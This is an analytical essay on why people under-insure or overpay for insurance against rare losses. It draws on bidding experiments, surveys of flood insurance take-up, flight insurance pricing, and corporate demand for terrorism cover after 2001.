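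Another possibility is that people take more care of money they have earned. Ozdemir and Morone argue that participants treat earnings as their own, but treat a sum from the experimenter as "manna from heaven". Someone who feels she is playing with the experimenter's money might refuse insurance for the thrill of the gamble, or spend a dollar on it without thinking. In both experiments where people earned their money, demand for insurance against rare losses was strong, which fits this idea.

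But participants in both experiments earned their money only in a loose sense. Nearly everyone passed the quiz. The students in Jena chose between ten pairs of lotteries, and the computer then played one of their choices, so luck helped determine whether they finished with 200 units or 500. Neither experiment compared these people with others who were given the same amount, so it is unclear how much earning the money affected the results.

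The rules for setting the price may have had a larger effect. A participant in a Vickrey auction who thinks the insurance is worth 30 cents and has seen others bid a dollar expects to lose whether she bids 30 cents or nothing, so she may as well bid nothing. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method draws the price at random, so even a low bid has some chance of success, and she has a reason to bid 30 cents. A wide range of possible prices may also inflate bids. Auctions may therefore push low bids down to zero while random prices raise them, even if participants in both would value the insurance equally.

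This could explain some of the zero bids in the auctions, but not why other people kept paying a dollar for cover worth 40 cents. It also implies that people at the lower peak did not necessarily ignore the risk. Some may have valued the insurance sensibly but given up trying to buy it.

Even without an auction, the floor at zero can make one careless group look like two. Suppose homeowners value the flood policy on average at its expected loss of 60 euros, but their answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 120 euros. Anyone whose answer would have been negative writes down zero. About 31% of the homeowners then answer zero, and another 31% answer more than 120 euros, twice the expected loss. The average answer is 84 euros, 40% above the expected loss, although no group in this population ignores or dreads floods.

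Many zeros and a high average are therefore not enough to establish a split. Careless answers can produce both, but they would not produce a gap in the middle. In this example, the bids of the other 38% of homeowners are spread fairly evenly between zero and 120 euros, and bids above that become steadily rarer, with no second peak. So carelessness alone cannot explain the auctions, where the bids had a second peak and the split persisted, but it may explain much of the pattern in experiments that asked each person only once.

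Some people also answer zero in surveys because they object to the question, perhaps believing that the government should pay for flood damage. Researchers call these answers protest zeros, and try to separate them from the zeros of people who place no value on insurance. Only about two-fifths of the averages that Mankai and colleagues collected come from studies that did so. Leaving protest zeros in the data will overstate the number of people who ignore the risk, though removing too many zeros may exclude people who really do ignore it.

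### What an average of 87% can hide

The review by Mankai and colleagues is the broadest summary of this research. It collects 65 estimates, from 38 studies between 2005 and 2021, of the average amount people would pay to insure against material losses with a probability of 5% or less. The estimates average 87% of the expected loss, which seems to show that people undervalue insurance slightly.

The figure depends heavily on which studies it includes. The eight laboratory averages had a mean of 178% of the expected loss. Averages from China had a mean of 45%, and those from Germany 159%. Respondents in the field may also doubt that an insurer would pay, a worry that laboratory experiments usually remove. Mankai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a risk of non-payment reduced willingness to pay by roughly 20%.

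Their treatment of extreme results matters even more. They began with 74 averages and dropped nine that had the highest ratios of willingness to pay to expected loss or the largest standard errors. Ozdemir and Morone's experiment is on their list of studies, but its average bids were roughly thirty or more times the expected loss. The eight laboratory averages in the sample have a mean of 178%, which is too low to include even one such figure, so the cut must have removed all four of the experiment's averages. Restoring a single average at thirty times the expected loss would raise the simple mean of the sample from 94% to about 138%. There are good statistical reasons to trim outliers, but here this removes some of the clearest examples of overpayment.

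Mankai and colleagues also found that when the stated probability was one percentage point lower, the ratio of people's offers to the expected loss was about 30% to 40% higher. They take this as a sign that people do not treat small stated probabilities as zero, but it could equally mean that people pay little attention to the probability. In Jena, the average bid hardly changed when the chance of losing everything halved, so the ratio of bid to expected loss almost doubled.

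Most importantly, the average could hide a split, as it did for the two villages of homeowners. For the flood policy, 87% of the expected loss is about 52 euros. The average would be 52 euros if every homeowner were willing to pay that amount. It would also be 52 euros if 30% would pay nothing and the other 70% would pay 1.24 times the expected loss, about 74 euros (0.7 × 1.24 ≈ 0.87), or if nine in ten would pay nothing and the tenth would pay 522 euros.

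The second case is plausible. Dupont-Courtade (2012), in *Insurance demand under ambiguity and conflict for extreme risks*, surveyed a large representative sample of the French public about unlikely losses, and more than a quarter refused insurance. The decision to insure and the amount people would pay also followed clearly different patterns, and an average combining the two would hide this.

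## Do homeowners skip flood insurance because they ignore the risk?

Most American homes at risk of flooding have no flood insurance. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners who want cover have to buy it separately, usually from the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program. Low sales could mean people ignore the risk, as some participants in the experiments seemed to. But homeowners may also go without cover because they are short of money, expect disaster aid or think their home policy already covers floods.

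### How many homes have cover?

The government's flood maps mark high-risk zones, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*. Estimates of the share of homes in these zones with flood insurance vary widely. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner 2021) found that fewer than 60% of single-family homes in the high-risk zones of 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states were insured between 2001 and 2017. *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand* (Bradt 2019) cites a national figure of about 49%.

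Newer figures suggest a lower rate. Neptune Flood's *Bridging the Flood Insurance Gap* (2025) counts 4.2 to 4.4 million properties with flood insurance and at least 9 million properties in the high-risk zones. About 39% of federal policies are outside those zones, according to CMM's *Most U.S. Homeowners Don’t Carry Flood Insurance Despite Growing Risk*. If the same share of all flood policies is outside the zones, roughly 2.6 million of the 9 million properties inside them are insured, or about 29%. The rate probably differs from Wagner's partly because Neptune includes inland areas and buildings other than family homes.

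That leaves about 1.7 million policies for the roughly 100 million buildings outside the zones, or fewer than 2 in 100. Many of these buildings may be in little danger. Neptune estimates that 77% of those at risk are uninsured, according to Insurance Journal's *Neptune Flood* (2025). If so, only about 7 million homes outside the zones are at risk, half the number that Neptune's own report implies. Neptune also sells flood insurance, so it has an interest in showing that many people lack it.

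In some recent floods, few properties had federal flood insurance. The flood of July 4, 2025 in central Texas did an estimated $18 to $22 billion of damage, and at most about 5% of properties in the affected regions had federal flood insurance, according to the reinsurer Munich Re's *US flood solutions*. Hurricane Helene flooded Tennessee and western North Carolina in September 2024. MoneyGeek's *flood insurance coverage by state* reports federal take-up rates of 0.7% in Tennessee and 2.6% in North Carolina, where three-quarters of the policies are on the coast, far from the flooded mountains.

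Flood maps may discourage people from buying insurance. A house with a 0.9% yearly chance of flooding is officially outside the high-risk zone, though it is hardly safer than one with a 1% chance. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Surface Tension* describes how households and lenders rely on the zone's boundary, even though much of the damage now happens outside it. Someone who goes without insurance because the map puts her house outside the zone is underestimating the risk rather than simply dismissing it, because she is trusting an official source that sorts houses into two classes.

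Take-up has also been low for disaster insurance sold outside the federal flood program. Few California homeowners bought earthquake insurance in the 1970s, according to *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978). Private insurers had sold it since 1916, and it cost about $2 a year for each $1,000 of cover on a wood-frame house. Some homeowners may have been right to refuse it, because wood-frame houses usually survive severe shaking with little damage and the policies did not pay for losses below 5% of the insured value.

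### What homeowners knew in 1974

Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. They chose the sample so that about half had insurance. This made it easier to compare buyers with non-buyers, but the survey can't show how common insurance was.

Many of the uninsured had never decided against buying insurance. More than 60% did not know that they could insure their homes against these disasters, even though the researchers visited only places where such insurance was sold. A tenth of the uninsured in flood areas and a quarter in earthquake areas did not know that it existed.

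Others did not know the price. Flood insurance cost about $3 a year per $1,000 of coverage because of a federal subsidy that more than half of the uninsured had not heard of. About 36% of the uninsured who knew they could buy it overestimated the price by more than a dollar, and another quarter could not name a price even when pressed. When asked the most they would pay, 27% of the uninsured who gave a figure named more than the real premium. If they meant it, they were going without insurance they wanted at its actual price.

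Finding out the price and terms of insurance would not have been difficult. One man had lived in Bakersfield, California, for 26 years without asking about earthquake insurance. On the morning of a group discussion for the study, he called his agent, who told him the price and the deductible. But most people had no wish to find out. Nearly two-thirds of the uninsured in flood areas had never thought about buying a policy, and the main reason people gave for not wanting one was that they did not need it.

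The researchers also tested whether homeowners' decisions made sense given their own beliefs. They divided the price each homeowner expected to pay for a dollar of cover by her estimate of the probability of a severe loss. If she thought cover cost $3 per $1,000 and the chance of a severe loss was 1 in 100, she would be paying $3 for something worth $10 on average, a ratio of 0.3. A risk-averse person should accept any ratio up to 1. A ratio above 10 is very hard to justify. The table leaves out people whom a lender or the government had required to buy insurance.

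| Homeowner's own beliefs | Flood, insured | Flood, uninsured | Earthquake, insured | Earthquake, uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected no damage | 10% | 29% | 2% | 12% |
| Could not estimate the price or the probability | 19% | 50% | 12% | 66% |
| Ratio of 1 or less | 42% | 9% | 33% | 5% |
| Ratio between 1 and 10 | 9% | 3% | 20% | 4% |
| Ratio above 10 | 20% | 9% | 33% | 13% |

Only 9% of uninsured homeowners in flood areas were going without insurance they would have considered a bargain, while 29% expected a severe flood to do no damage to their homes. Half did not know enough to work out whether insurance was worth buying. But not knowing the price is partly a result of indifference, since people rarely learn the price of something they don't think they need.

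Some insured homeowners resembled the overpayers in the experiments. A fifth of the insured in flood areas and a third in earthquake areas had paid more than ten times what their cover was worth by their own estimates. They may also have wanted protection against smaller losses, which the calculation leaves out, but Kunreuther and colleagues thought it more likely that they had not compared price and probability at all. The estimates may also be unreliable, because insured homeowners might exaggerate the danger to justify buying cover, while uninsured homeowners might play it down to justify going without.

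### Disaster aid and mistaken cover

Homeowners have less reason to buy flood insurance if the government will pay for the damage. Those surveyed in 1974 had some reason to hope it would. After Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, the government forgave the first $5,000 of victims' disaster loans and charged 1% interest on the rest. Congress withdrew these terms in 1973, only a year before the interviews.

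Even so, about three-quarters of the uninsured who expected to lose $10,000 or less said they would get no federal aid, as did most of those who expected to lose more. Kunreuther and Slovic concluded that hopes of generous relief could not explain why people neglected insurance. The answers may show only that people had never considered how they would recover from a disaster, as the 1978 book suggests, but in that case they could hardly have been counting on aid.

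Researchers in other countries give disaster aid a larger role. Raikes, Henstra and Thistlethwaite (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward Policy Instruments for Flood Risk Management*, list disaster aid and low awareness of the risk among the barriers to flood insurance in Canada. Of the 2,650 Canadians they surveyed in high-risk areas, 90% thought that flood maps should be public, but 81% had not looked at the maps for their own community. Mushonga and Mishi (2022), in *Natural hazard insurance demand*, cite research in Vietnam that also points to government aid and lack of awareness. Neither source separates the effect of aid from the effect of low awareness, and someone who has never looked at a flood map may not have thought much about aid either.

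Federal aid in the United States is a poor substitute for flood insurance. Bradt, Kousky and Wing (2021) describe it as limited and inconsistent, though they think most people believe otherwise. About 60% of the government's individual assistance after floods goes toward temporary housing, which flood insurance does not cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Few Homeowners Buy Flood Insurance When Not Required, Study Says* (2006). This is one reason RAND's *Evaluating National Flood Insurance* predicts that selling more policies would do little to reduce such aid.

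Some people go without flood insurance because they think they already have it. A man in Norristown, Pennsylvania, told Kunreuther's team that after Hurricane Agnes flooded his house, he assured a neighbor he was covered, but then learned from his agent that his policy covered fire and not floods.

Many people wrongly think their home or renters' insurance covers floods. In a survey for the insurer Allstate, 44% of people with such insurance thought it did, while only 15% said they had bought a federal flood policy, according to Carrier Management (2013). Even if all of the 15% were among the 44%, the remaining 29% were probably wrong about their cover. These people may take the risk of a flood quite seriously, but sales figures don't distinguish them from people who ignore it.

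### Money, prices and mortgage rules

A homeowner in one of the 1974 discussions said that "a blue-collar worker doesn't just run up there with $200" and buy a policy. Insured homeowners had higher incomes than uninsured ones, but income only weakly predicted who had insurance after the researchers accounted for other factors. Whether people saw the hazard as serious and whether they knew someone with a policy were much better predictors. People who met both conditions were about 55 percentage points more likely to have insurance than those who met neither. Having insurance may itself explain some of that gap, since a person who has just bought a policy has reason to talk about it with her neighbors and may learn that some of them have one too.

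Income may matter more now that the subsidies are shrinking. In 2012, Congress began to phase out discounts on older houses, and many homeowners called the price increases unfair and the flood maps inaccurate, according to Kunreuther's *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program* (2018). The government then adopted a new pricing system, Risk Rating 2.0, and finished introducing it in 2023. A December 2025 study found that the higher premiums substantially reduced take-up, with steep declines in poorer communities, according to Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Flood insurance costs are rising. Florida keeps paying, other states drop it* reports that 188,000 people in Texas, or 24% of policyholders, dropped their federal policies in four years. Most had probably not dismissed the risk, since they had been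 paying for flood insurance.

Mortgage rules make some people buy flood insurance whatever they think of the risk, so purchases don't always show how homeowners judge it. Fewer than 275,000 homeowners bought federal flood policies in the program's first four years, when buying was voluntary. Rapid City, South Dakota, had 29 policies when a flood did $163 million of damage there in June 1972. The following year, Congress made flood insurance a condition of federally backed mortgages in high-risk zones, and by July 1977 there were more than a million residential policies. The number of communities in the program also rose from under 3,000 to more than 15,000, so the rule was not the only cause of the growth.

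RAND calls compliance with the rule considerable but uneven, whereas Wagner says that the government does not enforce the rule and that many homeowners have never heard of it. She cites a case study in which 45% of high-risk homeowners had mortgages that required flood insurance, but only 16% had a policy. Enforcement affects how to interpret the sales figures, because a homeowner who buys insurance only to satisfy her bank may place no value on it.

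### Refusing insurance sold below cost

Wagner's study is the strongest evidence that high prices do not explain most refusals. In the high-risk zones she examined, the average premium was about two-thirds of the program's expected payout on the same house. Over 40% of homeowners there still had no insurance, although any risk-averse person who understood the offer should have taken it.

To estimate what people would pay at other prices, she used the reforms that Congress passed in 2012 and 2014, which raised premiums on houses built before the rules on elevated foundations but not on newer ones. She compared how purchases changed for the two groups and calculated that a 10% increase in price reduced purchases by about 2.5%. From this she estimated that only about half of high-risk homeowners would pay a premium equal to their expected payout.

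A premium that is low on average can still be too high for a particular house. The program set prices by broad categories, so a homeowner who knew that her street drained well might have been right not to buy. If many non-buyers were like her, owners of the safest houses would have been the first to stop buying insurance when prices rose, and the average claim among those still insured would have risen. Wagner found no clear sign of this after accounting for foundation height.

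She also considered disaster aid and lack of credit, and concluded that they seemed to matter less than mistakes such as underestimating the risk. But she can't tell from her model which mistake homeowners make, because it combines everything that makes going without insurance look better than it is into a single number, which she calls a friction. For example, a homeowner who thinks floods are impossible can have the same friction as one who thinks her home policy covers them. Collier and colleagues, who cite her results, say the exact cause of such low demand is still unclear.

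Another of Wagner's results suggests that homeowners do not ignore the risk completely. At the same price, demand for insurance was 25% lower for houses that had to meet the elevation rules, and the insurer's costs were 31% lower. If nobody paid attention to flood risk, a raised foundation would not make people less willing to insure. Many homeowners seem to know that some houses are safer than others, even if they undervalue insurance overall.

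### What people believe about the chance of a flood

In Neptune's annual survey, nearly 70% of people without flood insurance said their main reason for not buying it was that they were not in danger. But that answer could come from someone who believes the chance of a flood is zero, someone who thinks the chance is small and the price too high, or someone whose house really is safe.

In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020) compared homeowners' beliefs about flood risk with official estimates. They surveyed 1,848 homeowners living behind river dikes. By law, most of these dikes had to withstand a flood expected once in 1,250 years. Respondents either estimated how often a flood would reach their home or ticked a box marked "never".

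About 28% of respondents said that a flood would never reach their home. Slightly more expected one at least once a century, and about 10% of all respondents expected one at least every ten years. Very few gave an answer between once a century and never, where the official figure lies.

This resembles the split in the bidding experiments, but here people disagreed about the probability. If the Dutch homeowner with the 60,000-euro flood risk thinks the chance is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000, she would consider 600 euros a fair premium, not 60. She could pay 300 euros for the policy and think it a bargain, while a researcher using the official probability would record her as paying five times the expected loss. Outside the laboratory, people may therefore be willing to pay a lot for insurance because they overestimate the probability of a disaster, rather than because they dread it or are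 unusually cautious.

Fewer homeowners may have meant "never" than said it. When the same homeowners described their risk in words, on a scale from no chance to a very high chance, fewer than 15% picked no chance. Some may have answered "never" because they thought a flood was very unlikely and did not want to work out a number. Some of those who did mean it were right, because the official maps show no water reaching their homes even in the worst flood.

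Most respondents to the Dutch survey overestimated the probability of a flood but underestimated how deep the water would be. For many, the second error was too small to cancel the first. Someone who expects a flood every 100 years instead of every 1,250, but imagines only half the damage, still overestimates her expected loss about sixfold. If American homeowners had similar beliefs, underestimating the probability could explain only a minority of refusals. But the survey did not measure what people would pay for insurance, so it doesn't show how many of those who overestimated the probability would have bought it.

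Browne, Knoller and Richter (2015) studied purchases instead of beliefs. They compared demand for flood insurance and bicycle-theft insurance from the same insurer. Bicycle theft is a small, fairly likely loss and a flood is a large, unlikely one, so the comparison is close to the urn game with real policies. According to Bradt, they found signs that people neglect unlikely outcomes and give too much weight to likely ones.

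One company sold both kinds of cover, so distrust of the insurer is unlikely to explain the difference. A tight budget is also a less convincing explanation when a household pays to insure a bicycle. But people may expect government help after a flood and not after a bicycle theft, and a cyclist who lives on a hill has good reason to insure only against theft. The comparison therefore supports the idea that people neglect rare losses, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

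### What sales figures leave out

Sales figures, like the yes-or-no offers in experiments, don't show how much people value insurance. Even a homeowner who knows what flood insurance costs and covers may place some value on it and still refuse it.

Some non-buyers do seem to be in this position. In a later survey, Kunreuther and other colleagues asked people what they would pay for flood insurance. Willingness to pay among residents of the high-risk zone was 47% to 59% of the median premium, so a typical resident would refuse the policy at its market price but still value it substantially. This figure, like the averages in the previous section, could include a group who would pay nothing.

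Wagner's figures don't settle this question either. Between 50% and 60% of the homeowners she studied bought insurance at two-thirds of their expected payout, and about half would have paid the full amount, so only around a tenth valued it somewhere in between. That would fit a population split into two groups, but also one whose valuations were spread widely with no peaks. To tell these apart, she would have needed to see what people did at much lower prices, which she couldn't do because the reforms only raised prices.

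Sales figures don't identify people who would overpay for insurance either, because they pay the market price like everyone else. Wagner's model can't identify them because she assumes that frictions only reduce demand. The 1974 survey gives some evidence about them, because interviewers asked insured homeowners how high the price would have to rise before they canceled. Roughly two-thirds of those in flood areas could answer, and 56% of that group said they would keep their policies at $6 or more per $1,000 of cover, at least twice what they were paying. But their premiums were subsidized, so even $6 may have been a fair price for some of those houses.

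## Do people overpay to insure against terrorism and air crashes?

Flight insurance pays a traveller's family if she dies in a plane crash. Many travellers have bought it at prices far above the expected loss, whereas a homeowner who refuses a flood policy priced below cost probably undervalues it. In *Flight Insurance and the Theory of Choice*, Eisner and Strotz (1961) asked why travellers bought flight insurance at such poor odds, and argued that the purchases contradict expected utility theory.

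### Flight insurance at poor odds

Flight insurance is still a poor bet. The online seller Insubuy, on its *Flight Insure* page, lists $300,000 of accident cover for $20 and $1 million for $65. Twenty dollars would be a fair premium for the smaller policy if the traveller had a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying on her trip. Fox's *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* reports more than 20,000 domestic airline departures a day in the United States in 2002. If a trip consists of two flights, a risk of 1 in 15,000 would mean that about two American airliners crashed every three days, killing everyone on board. Even if one airliner a year crashed with no survivors, the fair premium would be about 8 cents, and the $20 policy would cost more than 200 times that.

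Ordinary risk aversion cannot justify paying 200 times the expected loss for insurance. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, a family should pay that much only if the insured person's death would leave it with less than half a percent of its present wealth. Such a family would do much better to buy ordinary life insurance, which also covers plane crashes.

Buying flight insurance is even harder to explain when ordinary life insurance is available. Suppose life insurance costs $1.30 for every dollar it pays out on average. A traveller should add to her cover until an extra dollar would be worth only 1.3 times as much to her family after her death as it is now. Flight insurance at $200 per dollar of average payout is then a very bad buy, because her family wouldn't need the money more after a plane crash than after a car crash. A traveller with no life insurance might find it hard to buy some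 for a single weekend, but that would hardly justify paying 200 times the expected loss.

The economist Edi Karni replied that flight insurance contradicts expected utility theory only under certain pricing formulas. Even under those formulas, he added, people's purchases are consistent with a more general version of the theory, in which the value of money can depend on what has happened to a person. But this version does not explain why a dollar should be worth so much more after one kind of death than another. Karni considers flight insurance more compelling evidence than most experiments, because travellers make real decisions.

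Those decisions are still weak evidence of how travellers think. Someone who believes that 1 in 15,000 trips ends in a fatal crash would consider $20 a fair price, so her mistake would be about the probability. Another might know that crashes are much rarer but buy the policy because she dreads them, or because $20 seems trivial next to the fare. The price also doesn't show how many travellers decline the policy, and some of them may place no value on it.

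### Cover against terrorism alone

*Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) tested whether the description of a policy changes what people will pay for it. In the best-known comparison, one group said how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight that covered death from terrorism, and another said how much they would pay for cover against death from any cause. The first group was willing to pay more on average.

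A policy that covers only deaths from terrorism cannot be worth more than one that covers death from any cause, if both pay the same amount. The broader policy pays whenever the narrower one does, and it also pays for deaths caused by an engine failure or a pilot's mistake. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this principle the conjunction rule: two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen.

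This is a clearer sign of error than a price above the expected loss. Great caution or a belief that terrorism is common could justify a high price, but neither is a reason to pay less for a policy that includes the same protection and more. The best justification might be that travellers suspect a policy covering "any cause" has exclusions in the small print, but trust one that names terrorism to pay out after a terrorist attack.

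Fox argues instead that people have to think of a danger before they can judge how likely it is, and most dangers never occur to them. The words "any cause" bring few specific events to mind, whereas "terrorism" suggests one that is easy to picture. People often judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it, so the narrower category can seem more likely than the broader one.

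The effect also appears with hospital insurance. Fox reports that in another of the 1993 comparisons, people would pay more for insurance covering hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering them "for any reason". Diseases and accidents are less dramatic than a hijacking, which suggests that a more specific description can raise what people will pay even when it does not arouse much fear.

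If this is right, the two groups in the bidding experiments may be more alike than they seem. A traveller who gives no thought to crashes might bid nothing for general cover, then bid far too much once somebody mentions hijackers. The flight comparison can't show that anyone does this, because different people priced the two policies. People who saw both policies might notice that one included the other, although people sometimes judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it, even when they consider the two side by side.

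The choices were also hypothetical, and a few very high bids could account for the higher average. Without the full distribution of bids, we can't tell whether naming terrorism affects most people.

No direct replication of the flight comparison seems to have been published. A related paper, *Giving more detailed information about health insurance* (2023), describes how listing particular medical events could make them seem more probable, but could also remind people that many of those events don't apply to them. Naming a cause might therefore lower bids if buyers think it doesn't apply to them. Travellers would probably find terrorism harder to dismiss, since everybody on the plane faces the same danger.

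### When terrorism cover was almost free

Before September 2001, American companies rarely had to think about what terrorism cover was worth, because their property insurance usually included it at almost no charge. Kunreuther and Pauly explain in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that most commercial property policies covered every cause of loss they did not specifically exclude. These policies commonly excluded floods, earthquakes and wars, but not terrorism.

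Insurers had some warning that covering terrorism was risky. Private insurers stopped covering it in South Africa after attacks in 1976 and in Northern Ireland after attacks in 1977. Attacks in London led insurers there to withdraw too, and in 1993 Britain created a government-backed pool to provide the cover. That year, a bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people and caused $725 million in insured damage. American insurers continued to cover terrorism and held no reserves for a major attack.

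The attacks of September 11, 2001 did nearly $80 billion of damage, about half of it insured. Most reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, then refused to cover terrorism, and the few that continued charged very high prices for limited protection. By early 2002, 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from their policies. Some property deals and at least one construction project stalled because companies could not find affordable cover.

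Kunreuther and Pauly compare two explanations for this reversal and think the second fits better. In the first, insurers follow expected utility theory. They don't know which unforeseen disaster might strike many customers at once, but they estimate the chance that one will and always charge a little extra for it. In the second, insurers ignore any risk below their threshold of concern, as some people in the urn game may have done. They charge nothing for such a disaster until it happens, then raise their prices sharply or withdraw.

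The low price is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems. Suppose an insurer thought there was a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that terrorists would destroy a $50 million office building. The fair premium for that risk would be $500. At the average rate large companies paid for property cover in 2007, insuring the building would cost about $247,000 a year, so the insurer could leave out the $500 without much affecting the total. Kunreuther and Pauly themselves point out that no insurer could afford to analyze every conceivable danger.

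The insurers' lack of reserves is harder to excuse. The $500 is only the expected loss on one building, and an insurer covering many buildings in lower Manhattan also needed enough capital to pay for an attack that damaged all of them. After 1993, insurers could have foreseen losses from terrorism. Even though their job is to assess risks, they seem to have neglected this one, much like the homeowners who thought a flood would never reach them.

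### Why the price rose

Some of the increase after 2001 reflected a reasonable change in the estimated risk. The 2001 attacks caused about 55 times the insured loss of the 1993 bombing. An insurer that had expected every attack to resemble the earlier one could have raised its estimate of the average loss many times over, even if it thought attacks were no more frequent. The attacks also showed that terrorism could produce claims on property, life, aviation and workers' compensation policies all at once, which made it riskier to cover.

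It is less clear whether the probability of an attack had changed. Fox notes that people tend to overreact to a striking event when the underlying risk is stable, and that tighter security may have made another suicide hijacking less likely. Passengers reacted strongly, with domestic air travel falling by more than 30% in the month after the attacks and remaining over 10% below its previous level more than six months later. But insurers could not assume that the next attack would involve a plane rather than, for example, a truck bomb, which better airport security would not stop.

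Insurers also had good reason to be cautious because their capital was limited. According to estimates that Kunreuther and Pauly cite, the American property insurance industry could have absorbed a $40 billion loss without much disruption, but a $100 billion loss would have bankrupted about 60 insurers. An insurer that might not survive the next attack would want a premium far above the expected loss. Insurers also couldn't estimate the probability of an attack with much confidence. A major rating firm said the results of terrorism models could vary by 200% or more. Investors outside the industry were also reluctant to take on the risk.

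Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The act required insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, but let insurers set the price and customers refuse. In return, the government would pay 90% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to $100 billion a year for the whole program. The government charged insurers no premium, though it could recover some of its costs after an attack through a surcharge on policyholders.

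The Act seems to have made insurers less careful about placing too much cover with one customer. Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2011), in an early version of *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, found that insurers charged more for ordinary property cover when one customer made up a larger share of their business. They found no significant effect of this kind for terrorism cover, where the government would bear much of a very large loss. We would expect this if fear of losing their capital had been an important reason for insurers' caution.

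### What companies were willing to buy

High insurance prices after a disaster do not show that people are overpaying, because people can refuse to buy, as most companies did when terrorism cover was expensive. The figures below come from the insurance brokers Marsh and Aon, whose customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

| Period | Share of companies buying terrorism cover | Typical price |
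|---|---|---|
| Early 2003 | 20–30% | About 10% of the property premium |
| 2004 | 45% at Marsh, 57% at Aon | About 3.5% of the property premium by the third quarter |
| 2007 | 59% at Marsh | $0.63 per $1,000 of cover |

Kunreuther and Pauly attribute the growth in sales partly to the fall in price. Government warnings about possible attacks in 2004 may also have increased demand, and executives may have worried that shareholders would sue them if an attack hit the company while it was uninsured. But if dread had made most companies willing to pay almost anything, many more would have bought cover in early 2003, when memories of the attacks were fresh.

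Some of those that refused may have thought another attack was too unlikely to worry about. Others may have expected the government to rescue them, as it rescued the airlines after September 11, or may have been short of cash.

*Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2013) examined the insurance purchases of 1,808 large American companies in 2007. The share that bought terrorism cover ranged from 17% in mining to 78% in real estate. In the New York area, demand was about 21% higher for terrorism cover and about 10% higher for ordinary property cover. Companies in greater danger of bankruptcy also bought more terrorism cover. These differences are mostly what we would expect if companies considered their exposure and how badly a loss would hurt them, though lenders may have required some real estate companies to buy terrorism cover.

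Companies paid an average of $4.94 per $1,000 for property cover, about eight times the price of terrorism cover. That price for terrorism cover would have been fair for a company with about a 1 in 1,600 chance each year of an attack that used up its whole policy. That chance would be far too high for most mines, but perhaps not for a skyscraper in Manhattan. A few years without a major attack after 2001 could not show whether companies overpaid, because a disaster that strikes once every 50 years on average has about an 89% chance of not happening in any given six years.

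Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also estimated that a 10% increase in the premium reduced the amount of terrorism cover companies bought by about 1.3%, and the amount of property cover by about 2.1%. Buyers who barely react to a higher price may value insurance at much more than it costs, so these companies might be willing to overpay.

However, the evidence that companies are less sensitive to the price of terrorism cover than of property cover is weak. The two estimates differ by 0.086, and their standard errors, which indicate how far chance might have moved each one, are 0.049 and 0.035. If the estimates are independent, the difference is about 1.4 times its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a test value of 22.9, but the ratio would be only about 6 even if the estimates were perfectly correlated. In the 2011 version, the researchers compared the two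 policies held by each company and found no significant difference once they accounted for companies negotiating price and cover together.

The low sensitivity to price also applies only to companies that had already bought terrorism cover, so it shows how much cover they gave up when the price was higher, not how many companies went without it. A company whose bank requires a certain amount of cover may keep buying that amount when the price rises, whatever its managers think of the risk.

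Managers may also be more willing than homeowners to pay for protection because the company pays the premium, while they could lose their bonuses or jobs if an uninsured building burned down. A manager who buys expensive terrorism cover may therefore be judging the danger to her career quite accurately, even if the policy is a poor bargain for shareholders. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues contrast their results with those of Grace, Klein and Kleindorfer (2004), who estimated that a 10% price increase reduced homeowners' demand for catastrophe cover by about 19%.

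There is much better evidence that sellers of terrorism insurance were cautious, and that estimates of the risk rose for good reason, than that buyers overpaid. The evidence of overpayment is stronger for flight insurance, because its price is far above any plausible expected loss. Some companies probably did pay too much for terrorism cover after 2001, but buying it does not by itself show that a company overpaid.

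Recent sales do not solve this problem, because the government still protects insurers against the largest losses. *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018) describes this protection as free up front. The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, 2026) breaks down take-up in 2025 by state and type of insurance, but take-up rates cannot show the most a company would pay.

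The program is due to run until the end of 2027. The Senate voted by unanimous consent on September 28, 2026, to extend it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). By then both houses had approved seven-year extensions, but with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). As long as insurers receive this protection without paying for it in advance, a company could pay the full market price for terrorism cover and still pay less than its expected loss.

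## Why would anyone treat a small probability as zero?

A company that refuses terrorism insurance may think it too expensive, but someone who bids zero for insurance in an experiment has refused it at any price. She may have dismissed the risk without thinking about it, or reasonably decided that it was not worth thinking about.

### A threshold of concern

The simplest explanation is that each person has a threshold of concern, p\*. If p, the probability she believes she faces, is below p\*, she acts as if it were zero. Otherwise, she weighs the loss like any other. Kunreuther (1981), in *The Economics of Protection Against Low Probability Events*, credits the idea to the researchers who ran the urn game and makes it the first step in a sequence of decisions. Only people whose perceived risk has passed the threshold go on to ask what insurance costs and whether they can afford it.

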